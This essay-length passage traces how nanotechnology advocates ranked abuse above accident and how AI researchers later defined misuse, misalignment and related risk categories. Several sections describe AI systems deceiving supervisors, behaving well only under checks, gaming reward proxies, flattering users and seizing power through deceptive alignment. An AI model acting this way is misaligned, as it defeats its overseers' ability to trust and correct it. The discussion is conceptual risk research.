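This is a better answer to accidents than to abuse. They thought Joy worried less about technology falling into "malicious hands" than about it getting "out of hand altogether", though they also quoted his line about the "terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". They relied mostly on the way laboratories work to guard against malicious users, because researchers watch one another's work and their networks help investigators trace a release and spread the knowledge needed to counter it. They accepted that loners such as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, could be a significant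 threat, though hardly to society as a whole. That is reasonable for bombs sent by post, but Joy argued that knowledge and self-replication would remove the limit on what a loner could do. Supervision by colleagues would also do little about a secret government laboratory, and consumer pressure of the kind used against modified maize would not reach a classified weapon.

### What the proposed remedies would prevent

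Drexler and his co-authors suggested dividing nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, limited assemblers, which are special-purpose machines that cannot copy themselves, could make it cheaply for everybody. People could then have excellent running shoes and pocket supercomputers within the rules. This addresses abuse because an assembler that makes only shoes will not make a weapon.

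Experiments would take place in sealed laboratories. A cubic micron has room for millions of components, so a laboratory could fit in a few cubic microns. A wall one centimetre thick around it would be like a wall kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate its contents. A researcher in Texas could run a laboratory in Maine and build anything in it, even something deliberately dangerous, but only information would come out.

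Such a sealed laboratory would contain accidents very well, but a user could still take out a tested weapon design as information. The proposal promised customers the secrecy of a Swiss bank, which would make it harder to notice what they were designing. Its proponents thought sealed laboratories would still help, because anyone who experimented outside one would stand out. That would not stop someone who took a design out legally and had access to an unrestricted factory, so the scheme depends on controlling the factories.

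The same chapter quotes Merkle, who wanted regulators to concentrate on systems that replicate and have no more than "normal concerns" about devices that do not. That focus makes sense if the main fear is grey goo, but less sense if the greater danger is large numbers of weapons that do not replicate.

Later proposals put the controls inside the factory. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control, which they said would prevent both runaway tiny machines and the manufacture of destructive products. It would be less reliable against weapons. A bulky factory with fixed machinery will not drift away on the wind, whoever owns it, but only working controls can keep it from making weapons. Drexler's 2015 version was a "restricted" nanofactory, able to make only a narrow range of products, though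 the range could grow over time. He thought it would be very difficult to turn one into a weapons factory without tools as capable as an unrestricted factory. But a government could develop its own unrestricted factory, and he acknowledged to Open Philanthropy that current policy offered no effective way to stop this.

Arms control is meant for that case. The 1991 book expresses the hope that countries will develop the technology in joint programmes, where each partner could inspect the others' work by taking part. Its last chapter includes an optimistic scenario in which the industrial democracies do this and use export controls left over from the Cold War to keep critical technologies from dictators. The book concedes that agreement would be neither easy nor likely.

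They also assumed that someone would eventually get around every rule. By then, they hoped, engineers would have developed machines that protect ecosystems and medical devices that act like an immune system, and could adapt both to fight novel weapons. They called this by far the greatest challenge their book discussed, and said the chief purpose of regulation was to allow time for it. Freitas observed that such defences work whatever the cause, just as fire engines and sprinklers help against both arson and accidental fires. An arsonist, however, can choose when to strike and disable the sprinklers first. Joy had complained in late 2000 that a defensive shield against replicators seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

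The most detailed rules, the Foresight Guidelines, dealt mainly with accidents, which the advocates ranked second to abuse. Three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Drexler (2001) called the guidelines an excellent start in *Nanotechnology*, a letter to the Foresight Institute's members, but admitted that "they primarily address accidents". He wrote that it was time to begin on "the harder problem of blocking deliberate abuse". The book had named abuse as the chief danger a decade earlier. The gap is understandable, because a voluntary code can lead well-meaning engineers to encrypt their blueprints but does not bind anyone who means harm.

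### Whether a ban would push research into secret programmes

Drexler and his co-authors argued against halting development of the technology, even if abuse is very dangerous and hard to prevent. They thought attempts to stop it would make things worse, and that more successful attempts would do more harm. A moderately successful campaign would push research out of public universities and into corporate and military laboratories. A more successful one would push it out of companies and into classified programmes. A "truly amazing success" would end most classified programmes and leave only those of thoroughly repressive governments.

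They conceded that a total ban would work, but only if it held in every capable country, including the Soviet Union, China, Iran and Iraq, and in the part of Colombia run by the Medellín cartel. Eventually it would also have to cover suburban garages, since an American high-school student had already built a scanning tunnelling microscope for a science fair.

The book's last chapter describes how such a ban might play out. Horror stories turn the public in the democracies against nanotechnology, and legislators outlaw it, but only after researchers have built primitive assemblers and published their methods. Governments know the technology's military potential and cannot be sure their rivals have stopped, so they set up secret programmes. Extremists start underground projects of their own, and eventually one of these efforts breaks loose on an unprepared world. The book cites the atomic bomb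 as a precedent. It spread from one country to a second in 49 months and to three more in the next 15 years, even though every bomb needs large quantities of exotic material, which molecular machines would not.

Freitas reduced the argument to two premises, that a ban on research will fail and that it will slow responsible people working on defences more than it slows attackers. He quoted the legal scholar Glenn Reynolds, who noted that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later fell on London. The example is weak because the British government could still do its own research, and other causes intervened in the nearly 70 years between the law and the missiles.

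The hopeful scenario in the 1991 book also complicates the case against a ban. In that scenario, classified programmes fall behind because their researchers cannot exchange information as freely as colleagues who publish. If so, a halt to open research would also slow the secret programmes, which could no longer borrow from it. The world might have fewer defences, but it would also face the weapons later. The case against a ban is therefore strongest once anyone can read how to build an assembler, and weaker before then. The book also gives a reason to doubt that an early ban is practical, which is that broad international regulation would be impossible until the technology existed and people could see its results. No government seems ever to have banned the research, so nobody has tested what a ban would do.

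Freitas objected only to a general ban. He wanted to outlaw the most dangerous systems and regulate the rest according to risk, much as governments treat paper aeroplanes, airliners and ballistic missiles differently. He conceded that criminals and rogue states could break a narrow ban too, so it would need monitoring and defences already in place. But a ban on foraging replicators would cost legitimate manufacturers almost nothing, so they would have little motive to evade it. He also noted that Joy had softened his position. By late 2003 Joy was saying that the technologies would not stop themselves and that people should "give the good guys a head start".

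In his 2001 letter, Drexler went further and argued for moving quickly. He reasoned that as the world's technical infrastructure improves, a project to build molecular weapons needs less money and fewer people, and becomes easier to hide. He therefore thought it better to develop the technology "while it's more difficult, expensive, and harder to conceal". But in the same letter he expected that methods of preventing abuse would take years or even decades to work out. He did not explain how to reconcile this with a faster programme, which would leave less time for that work.

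### What the ranking depends on

Drexler and his co-authors summed up their advice as "ordinary care in avoiding accidents and extraordinary care in preventing abuse". The advice ranks the two dangers by how much of each would remain after sensible precautions. Abuse could rank higher even if it were unlikely, as long as accidents were much easier to prevent, so the ranking depends heavily on the argument about accidents.

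That argument is somewhat easier to make because the authors count building any omnivorous replicator as abuse. In one scenario in the last chapter, a military research group "with more cleverness than sense" builds a monster replicator that eats everything. The group presumably does not want that result, so it is an accident in the usual sense. The authors call the scenario absurd, at least partly because published warnings already exist and the public would not embrace a new technology so uncritically. They do not say there that the machine is impossible.

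Some of the reasons to worry about abuse would hold even if replicators could easily escape. A factory that can fill an arsenal in days would be dangerous, and governments have often used the weapons they built. But calling abuse the greater danger, rather than a very serious one, requires comparing the probabilities of abuse and accident. The 1991 work does not include such a comparison, and later surveys of researchers supplied little more than informed guesses.

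The advocates also had an interest in ranking abuse above accident, because that ranking favoured the continued development they wanted. If the main danger is an accident, each laboratory that stops work makes the world a little safer, but if it is a hostile government, responsible countries that stop may leave that government to develop the technology alone. Khushf (2004), writing from outside the movement in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, observed that the Foresight Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology celebrated molecular manufacturing and wanted it to advance. In his account, they tried to show that responsible development was possible to allay fears like Joy's. The Foresight Institute's press release of June 2004 opened by calling the fear of grey goo "overactive".

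Warning about abuse was not good publicity for nanotechnology either. Drexler and his co-authors warned in 1991 that campaigners who dwelt on military uses could drive research into secrecy, and in 2015 Drexler was still worried that a discussion centred on arms control would frame the technology wrongly. If the advocates had wanted only to reassure people, they could have played down both accidents and abuse.

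Fear of abuse could also bring in money. In his letter asking members to help prevent a nanotechnology "Sept. 11", Drexler called donations of cash or stock the most urgent need, and an anonymous supporter had offered to match new gifts up to $35,000. Fear of accidents had reduced scientific support for the movement, so it stood to gain from ranking abuse as the greater danger. That is a good reason for outsiders to check the ranking, though it is not evidence that the ranking is wrong.

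## Nanotechnology and superintelligence in the same lists of risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the nanotechnology movement's ranking of abuse above accident into a general study of how humanity might end. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) compared nanotechnology with nuclear war, engineered disease, asteroids and superintelligence, meaning an artificial mind far more capable than any human one. Bostrom had presented an earlier version in April 2001 to a gathering of Foresight Institute supporters in Palo Alto.

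By his definition, an existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He called sudden extinctions "bangs", and his definition covered both accidents and deliberate acts of destruction. He listed them roughly in order of how probable he thought they were, and the first six were:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
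2. nuclear holocaust
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are unknowingly living
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered biological agent
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or "gray goo"

Asteroids and comets came tenth on Bostrom's list. He offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. He gave no probability for any single entry, but he thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

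### Why malice came first and grey goo sixth

In Bostrom's first entry, a malicious person releases self-replicating robots the size of bacteria that can feed on dirt or other organic matter. The robots could eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight. Bostrom thought such a robot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it. Until the defence was ready, safety would depend on keeping the technology from people who would misuse it. That could be difficult because the robots, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require rare isotopes or large, conspicuous plants to make.

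A defence that stopped terrorists would still leave the danger of an arms race between states. On this danger, Bostrom relied on a paper that Mark Gubrud wrote for a Foresight Institute conference. Gubrud argued that an arms race based on molecular manufacturing would be less stable than a nuclear one, because each side would have an overriding reason to keep building weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

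The advocates of nanotechnology worried mostly about weapons that do not copy themselves, and thought hardly anybody would want a free-range replicator. Bostrom's malicious individual does use one, so his first and sixth entries describe much the same catastrophe with different people behind it. This part of his case therefore depends on somebody being willing to destroy everyone, himself included, and Bostrom thought such a person would turn up. He imagined designs for dangerous replicators already on the internet and assemblers within reach of many laboratories, and predicted that the technology would soon spread to "rogue nations", hate groups and perhaps lone psychopaths. In that situation he wanted states to restrict assemblers until defences were ready, and to use force as a last resort against any country that refused.

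He listed the engineers' familiar precautions against accidents, such as sealed containers and dependence on an artificial chemical, and concluded that accidents were a smaller concern than malice. He supported this by citing *Engines of Creation*, Freitas's calculations and a Foresight Institute briefing called "Accidents, Malice, Progress, and Other Topics". His ranking of the two risks therefore came at least partly from the nanotechnology movement's own writings.

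### Accidents with weapons

After ranking grey goo low, Bostrom added that the distinction between the accidental and the deliberate, on which that ranking depends, "can become blurred". He compared nanotechnology with nuclear technology. In principle, engineers could use nuclear technology only for reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, it may be very hard to stop states from also building weapons, and an arms race can leave rivals with large arsenals on hair-trigger alert, so that a war could start by accident. He thought the same could happen with nanotechnology if armed forces adopted it in forms that carried unavoidable risks.

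The comparison is based on a real incident in January 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile launched from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin, with the nuclear suitcase open in front of him, had a few minutes to decide whether to fire back. He correctly concluded that the radar was in error. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) recount the incident in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection they edited, drawing on a chapter by the arms control specialist Joseph Cirincione. Had Yeltsin fired, he would have used the weapons deliberately but started a war by mistake.

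Bostrom added that a state may find it useful to make its own weapons risky. He took the point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately carry out a suicidal threat can still frighten a rival by creating a situation it might lose control of.

A weapon that goes off when nobody intends it to counts as neither accident nor abuse, because accidents are defined as failures of peaceful devices and abuse as deliberate use. This is a bigger problem for the definitions than for the ranking of the two risks. The advocates' reasons for dismissing accidents concern factories and don't apply to arsenals. If states are as likely to build molecular weapons as the advocates feared, accidents with those weapons become more likely too.

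### Superintelligence by mistake and on purpose

The fourth risk on Bostrom's list is that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, for example by turning what should be a means into the final goal. In his illustration, people who mean no harm ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. Bostrom listed no engineering precautions of the kind he listed for grey goo, and referred readers to *Friendly AI*, a 2001 work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

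Bostrom did consider people who might use a superintelligence for their own ends, but he put them under a different heading, "shrieks". These are futures in which some very advanced civilization arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. One of them is a repressive world government. Bostrom suggested that a small group could form one if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The future might then reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of the machine's owners or designers. AI researchers would now call this misuse, though the group might sincerely believe it was doing good.

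Bostrom also listed the shrieks in rough order of probability. He put "flawed superintelligence", in which a superintelligence takes over and pursues faulty goals, just above the repressive regime. Since such a regime could also come to power without any AI, the risk of one that depends on a superintelligence must be lower still. He therefore ranked malice above mistake for nanotechnology, but mistake above deliberate control for superintelligence. He did not explain the difference, and the order is too rough to support firm conclusions.

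Bostrom also thought the order in which the two technologies arrived would matter. He preferred to have superintelligence early, because it could speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period before defences were ready. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His preference means facing the fourth risk on his list sooner to reduce the first, and it depends on his assumption that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. Drexler later gave a reason to think that nanotechnology could bring AI closer, telling Open Philanthropy in 2015 that molecular manufacturing could cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by a factor of roughly a million.

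### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008 Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked the participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are the median answers for the six causes that scored highest for extinction:

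| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The respondents' median estimate for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is ten times that for a nanotechnology accident, which agrees with the order in Bostrom's list. Superintelligent AI tied with nanotechnology weapons for the highest estimate. The estimate for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so the respondents apparently thought that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. Bostrom and Cirkovic similarly remarked that, in Yudkowsky's picture of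 AI, people may be either completely safe or altogether doomed.

The poll is very weak evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom called it informal and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They did not state how many people answered. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, in which case the medians are too high. The speakers included astronomers, an evolutionary biologist and an insurance specialist, and few people in such a mixed audience can have known much about both molecular machines and AI. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most.

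Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median estimate for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is higher than the one for extinction by all wars, although such weapons would most obviously be used in a war. Respondents may have been thinking of terrorists, or they may not have compared their two answers.

Nanotechnology was also the only technology whose accidents had a separate row. The survey combined deaths from engineered pandemics whether a terrorist released the germ or it escaped from a laboratory, and deaths from superintelligent AI whether the machine had faulty goals or a malicious owner. The survey therefore cannot be used to determine how participants would have ranked AI misuse against misalignment. For nanotechnology, it is evidence at most that participants who were given separate rows for accident and abuse ranked them in the usual order. Bostrom helped write the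 questions, so the survey is not independent of his 2002 list.

### Where the organizers and editors put each technology

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, launched at the conference, divides its chapters on particular dangers into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Its editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, put AI under unintended consequences, with climate change, pandemics and particle accelerators. They put nanotechnology under hostile acts, with nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology and totalitarianism.

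The editors' summary of Yudkowsky's AI chapter describes two ways developers could fail to make a superintelligence safe. They could give it a goal that sounds good but is badly misguided, which is a philosophical failure, or they could choose a good goal and implement it wrongly, which is a technical failure. Neither failure requires anyone to mean harm, so the chapter fits its place in the book well.

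Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder wrote the nanotechnology chapter, which fits less neatly. They discussed war, economic disruption, oppressive government, environmental damage and replicators that eat the biosphere. In their closing assessment, they thought the chance that at least one powerful actor would be insane was "not small". But they also saw a "considerable" likelihood that somebody would build devastating weapons and release them accidentally, perhaps through automated systems that were too sensitive. Bostrom's comparison with nuclear arsenals involves the same kind of accident. For both malice and accident, they proposed keeping the number of actors trying to possess such weapons as small as possible until there were adequate defences.

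Three days after the launch, Treder and Phoenix were scheduled to speak at the conference on molecular manufacturing. The organizers had placed their talk in the session on unintended consequences, directly after Yudkowsky's talk on AI. The session on hostile acts covered only nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. A talk on biosecurity, which the editors had classed under hostile acts, was in the session on nature, with comets and cosmic rays. Some of these placements may have been made to fit speakers into the timetable.

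The editors warned that they used the categories for convenience and that the choice between them was "often fairly arbitrary". They pointed out that even an earthquake is only partly a natural risk, since it would do little damage if everyone lived in tents. The fact that AI and nanotechnology appear in different parts of the book is therefore weak evidence that anyone had a worked-out theory of how their risks differ.

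### Open Philanthropy's assessment in 2015

Open Philanthropy asked the more practical question of what a donor could usefully do about the risk. The charity evaluator GiveWell published the assessment, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, in June 2015, when Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell. "Atomically precise manufacturing" is Drexler's later name for molecular manufacturing.

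Like the advocates, the staff considered cheap, mass-produced weapons the main danger. They guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones, and uranium-enrichment centrifuges that would be much easier to make. Molecular manufacturing might therefore help spread nuclear weapons. Phoenix suggested to them that one country might use force to stop another from acquiring the technology.

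GiveWell's reviewers write in their summary that people would have to design grey goo deliberately, but the body of their review attributes this claim to Drexler, so it is not independent support for his argument. Phoenix believed that somebody would probably try to make grey goo eventually, although he and Drexler both expected other dangers to come sooner. Two scientists outside the movement, Richard Jones and Adam Marblestone, thought a grey goo catastrophe was distant and perhaps unlikely. The reviewers were "highly uncertain" whether grey goo was possible, how much molecular manufacturing would help anyone build it, and whether anyone would want to.

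They also found no scientific consensus that the technology was feasible, and the experts they interviewed disagreed about when it might arrive. Drexler and Phoenix, the most optimistic, thought it might take a decade with substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The staff concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. The experts thought its development was very unlikely to surprise a close observer unless it happened in a secret crash programme. The staff gave no probability of extinction to compare with the 5 per cent from 2008, and they had worked for a fixed time without checking the subject to their usual standard.

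### Whether AI researchers took the division from nanotechnology

Bostrom cited the nanotechnology movement when he ranked malice above accident for nanotechnology. For superintelligence, he relied instead on Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI*, which was on the website of the Singularity Institute, a research group Yudkowsky had helped found in 2000. Whether any of the institute's early texts applied the nanotechnology movement's division between accident and abuse to AI remains an open question.

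Some people took part in both discussions. Bostrom thanked Freitas and Treder for comments on his paper, and Joy for conversations about it. Yudkowsky, Phoenix and Treder wrote for the same book in 2008. Dario Amodei heard Drexler's argument about accidents in 2015. The idea could have spread through any of these contacts, but none of them proves that it did.

The early lists give some reason to doubt that anyone had deliberately copied the division between accident and abuse from nanotechnology to AI. Anyone doing so would probably have written two AI entries to match the two for nanotechnology. The 2008 survey and Bostrom's 2002 list of "bangs" each have two entries for nanotechnology and only one for AI. Bostrom lists control of a superintelligence by a small group under another heading. Joy came closer in 2000, since his warning about accidents and abuses covered robotics as well as nanotechnology,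 but he ranked neither accidents nor abuses above the other.

AI researchers could also have found the distinction in biology. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes distinguish biosafety, which concerns accidental infection and escape, from biosecurity, which concerns theft and deliberate release. Bostrom's own entry on engineered disease begins with a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" and then describes an accident in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice produced a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated animals. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that people might make lethal biological weapons "on purpose, or even by mistake", and wondered whether society could protect itself against "error or terror". The distinction is much older than any of these technologies, since criminal law has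 long treated intentional and unintentional killings differently.

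## What misalignment and misuse mean, and the dispute over the word "accident"

When AI researchers began to classify AI risks in print, they started with accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defined an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The paper dealt with systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

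Drexler thought engineers could rule out the worst accidents. Amodei had heard Drexler's argument the year before, but the paper he co-wrote emphasized accidents and treated them as an unsolved research problem.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is about deliberate harm. It defines malicious use as a person or organisation using AI, or tampering with someone else's AI system, to make other people, organisations or groups less secure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition.

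A year later, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called the division into misuse and accident "a prevailing approach in the field". They used "misuse" to mean unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user is malicious, as with faked videos meant to disrupt politics. They used "accidents" to mean harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. They accepted both categories but thought the pair left out harms that come from competition and incentives.

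They also noted that people concerned with misuse wanted to learn from other fields whose results can be used for peaceful or hostile purposes, and gave biotechnology as the example. This is consistent with AI researchers having taken the distinction from biology, but it doesn't prove that they did.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They replaced the old pair with four areas, which they apply to AI in general:

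| Area | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally instructs the system to do harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that its actions will have that effect | An AI running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance |
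| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions |

The definition of misalignment depends on what it means for a machine to know something, and Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. A system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system or its training, where the system could in principle predict it. The system need not be able to state the reason, just as a person can act on a bias without being aware of it. It is enough that researchers could detect the reason in the system's internal activity.

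A system can be misaligned without being hostile to its makers. An assistant that flatters people because its trainers rewarded agreement is misaligned, and so is a lending program that has learned to mark down minority applicants. If a system tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral, but nobody told it where the user was, it has made a mistake and is not misaligned.

### The international report's three categories

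*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, so its vocabulary is about as official as any. It divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse, also called "malicious use", is using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society.

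They define misalignment as a tendency in an AI system to act against what people intend or value, or against their norms. The people in question may be the system's developers or users, a particular community or the whole of society, depending on the case. This definition is broader than DeepMind's, which refers only to the developer's intent. It also describes a tendency, so a system can be misaligned before it has harmed anyone.

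Bengio and colleagues describe two ways such a tendency can arise. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

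They put misalignment under malfunctions, as something that makes "loss of control" more likely. This means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. But they note that someone might also build or instruct a system to escape control out of malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, or emotional attachment to the system. A deliberate act can therefore appear under malfunctions, and they acknowledge that their categories overlap.

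### Why "misalignment" displaced "accident"

In 2019, people usually contrasted misuse with accident. The title of a paper by two philosophers, *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), contrasts it with misalignment instead. They call an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

Shah and colleagues sorted AI risks by the remedies they need, so they had good reason to split the old category of "accident" into mistakes and misalignment, which need very different ones. An AI system once recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza because it did not recognize a joke. They class this as a mistake, and they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to prevent most serious mistakes. Testing is less reliable when a system behaves well only while someone is checking, so for misalignment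 they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring.

Misalignment is also a property of the system, not an event like an accident. Researchers can therefore look for it in a model that has not yet done any damage, whereas the risk of a mistake depends on where somebody uses the model. The change in terms is incomplete, however, because the "malfunctions" category in the international report still includes both fabricated facts and loss of control, much as "accidents" once did.

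The associations of the word "accident" caused a separate argument.

### Krueger's objection and the replies

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) asked his colleagues to stop dividing existential risk (x-risk) from AI into accident and misuse. He expected developers to deploy AI recklessly, without properly counting the harm to others, as he thought usually happens when such technology is unregulated. He wrote that calling the resulting disaster an accident absolves the people responsible, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did.

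He thought "misuse" was no better, because it suggests that the developers had wicked aims and that the technology did exactly what they wanted. He argued that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He illustrated the post with a slide on legal notions of culpability. Criminal law has names for this middle ground, such as recklessness, when a person sees a risk and takes it anyway, and negligence, when a person should have seen the risk.

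Several readers replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, pointed out that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and that people do blame Boeing for them. He thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", sounded more like an excuse, since it implies that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

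Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, noted that President Carter's commission on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep the word, or one like it, to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. He said newcomers tend to assume he means the deliberate version, even after he has told them many times that he does not.

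Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Rob Bensinger, who also defended the distinction, thought it depended on whether the developers intended the bad result. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that they sought the result or only that they could predict it, and suggested that "unintentional" was usually a better word than "accident".

Bensinger objected instead that "accident" sounds minor. People use it for a broken plate, and he thought destroying a universe was "a bit worse than that". But he did not want to replace it with "recklessness", as another reader had proposed, because researchers who do not feel reckless might conclude that the warning was meant for somebody else.

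People in different industries use the word "accident" differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. One reader noted that people in aviation call every such loss an accident, however seriously the engineers take the risk. Another wrote that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it suggests the driver is not to blame.

The Boeing and Three Mile Island examples show that "accident" doesn't always excuse people. They don't address the complaint that the word groups harms somebody foresaw and accepted with harms nobody foresaw. "Unintended" would give Byrnes the contrast he needs without implying that the harm was a surprise. He and Krueger agreed more than the post's title suggests. Krueger said he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed that it was a poor one for existential risk from AGI.

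### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer's own tests show a system deceiving its supervisors, and the developer releases it anyway to get ahead of a rival. The system then does serious harm that the developer did not want. This is misalignment under both official definitions, because neither depends on what the developer foresaw. Byrnes would call it an accident, and it seems Bensinger would too, but Krueger would not.

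Drexler and his co-authors would have called the nanotechnological equivalent an abuse, since they counted any effort to build an omnivorous replicator as one. A reckless builder therefore falls under abuse in the nanotechnology debate but under misalignment in the AI debate. Any comparison of how the two fields rank their dangers has to allow for this difference, because it changes the size of both categories.

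The case is less clear if the developer has knowingly accepted the harm. Shah and colleagues treat flattery as misalignment, but a company might notice that its assistant flatters people and let the flattery continue because customers like it. It is debatable whether the flattery is then still "against the intent of the developer".

In a second case, a would-be dictator builds a powerful AI to seize control of a country, but the AI pursues a goal of its own. Bensinger classifies this as an accident. He argued that what the dictator wanted does not matter if the dictator is completely unable to achieve it, and that events would go much as they would in any other accident. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung support part of this reasoning by arguing that nobody could use an AGI to set up a dictatorship unless it was aligned enough to obey.

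Bensinger is right about what would happen after the AI stopped obeying. But the dictator's malice may be why the AI exists, and keeping powerful AI away from people like him would have prevented the disaster as surely as better alignment would have. The AI might also obey long enough to win him the country before turning on him, in which case he would have got some of what he wanted. Shah and colleagues' more practical answer to such mixed cases is to apply the remedies for both misuse and misalignment.

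The third case is an AI that obeys a harmful order. If a user gives the order and the developer would have forbidden it, this is plainly misuse, but it may also be misalignment. A system that helps a hacker after its developer trained it to refuse causes harm against the developer's intent, and may well do so knowingly, in DeepMind's broad sense of the word. Under the international report's definition, the same system could be aligned with its user but misaligned with its developer and with society.

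If a developer orders its own AI to cause harm, as when a government builds an AI and tells it to attack a neighbour, the case fits neither of DeepMind's categories, because nothing has gone against the developer's intent. Bengio and colleagues can call this malicious use, since their definition does not mention the developer. The omission is understandable in DeepMind's paper, which is about what a well-meaning developer can do, but it leaves out something close to what Drexler and his co-authors feared most in 1991, a state that makes weapons in its own factories. A comparison with nanotechnology works better if misuse is defined without reference to the developer.

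### How researchers weigh the two risks

The nanotechnology advocates broadly agreed that abuse was the greater danger, but AI researchers have no such agreement. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey that, unlike the 2008 Oxford survey, separated the causes of an AI disaster. They asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible. The scenarios included misuse, war and takeover by a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely.

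Recent assessments do not give probabilities that would settle the matter. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, but do not rank misuse against misalignment.

They do break down the kind of misalignment that worries them most, which they call deceptive alignment. Here a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not want, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. This requires three things:

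1. The system can plan ahead, which they think very likely as capabilities improve.
2. Training rewards something other than what the developers meant, which they describe as very common and hard to avoid.
3. The system comes to hold an undesirable long-term goal as a result, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. They had seen systems learn wrong goals, but not yet long-term ones.

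Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the third step.

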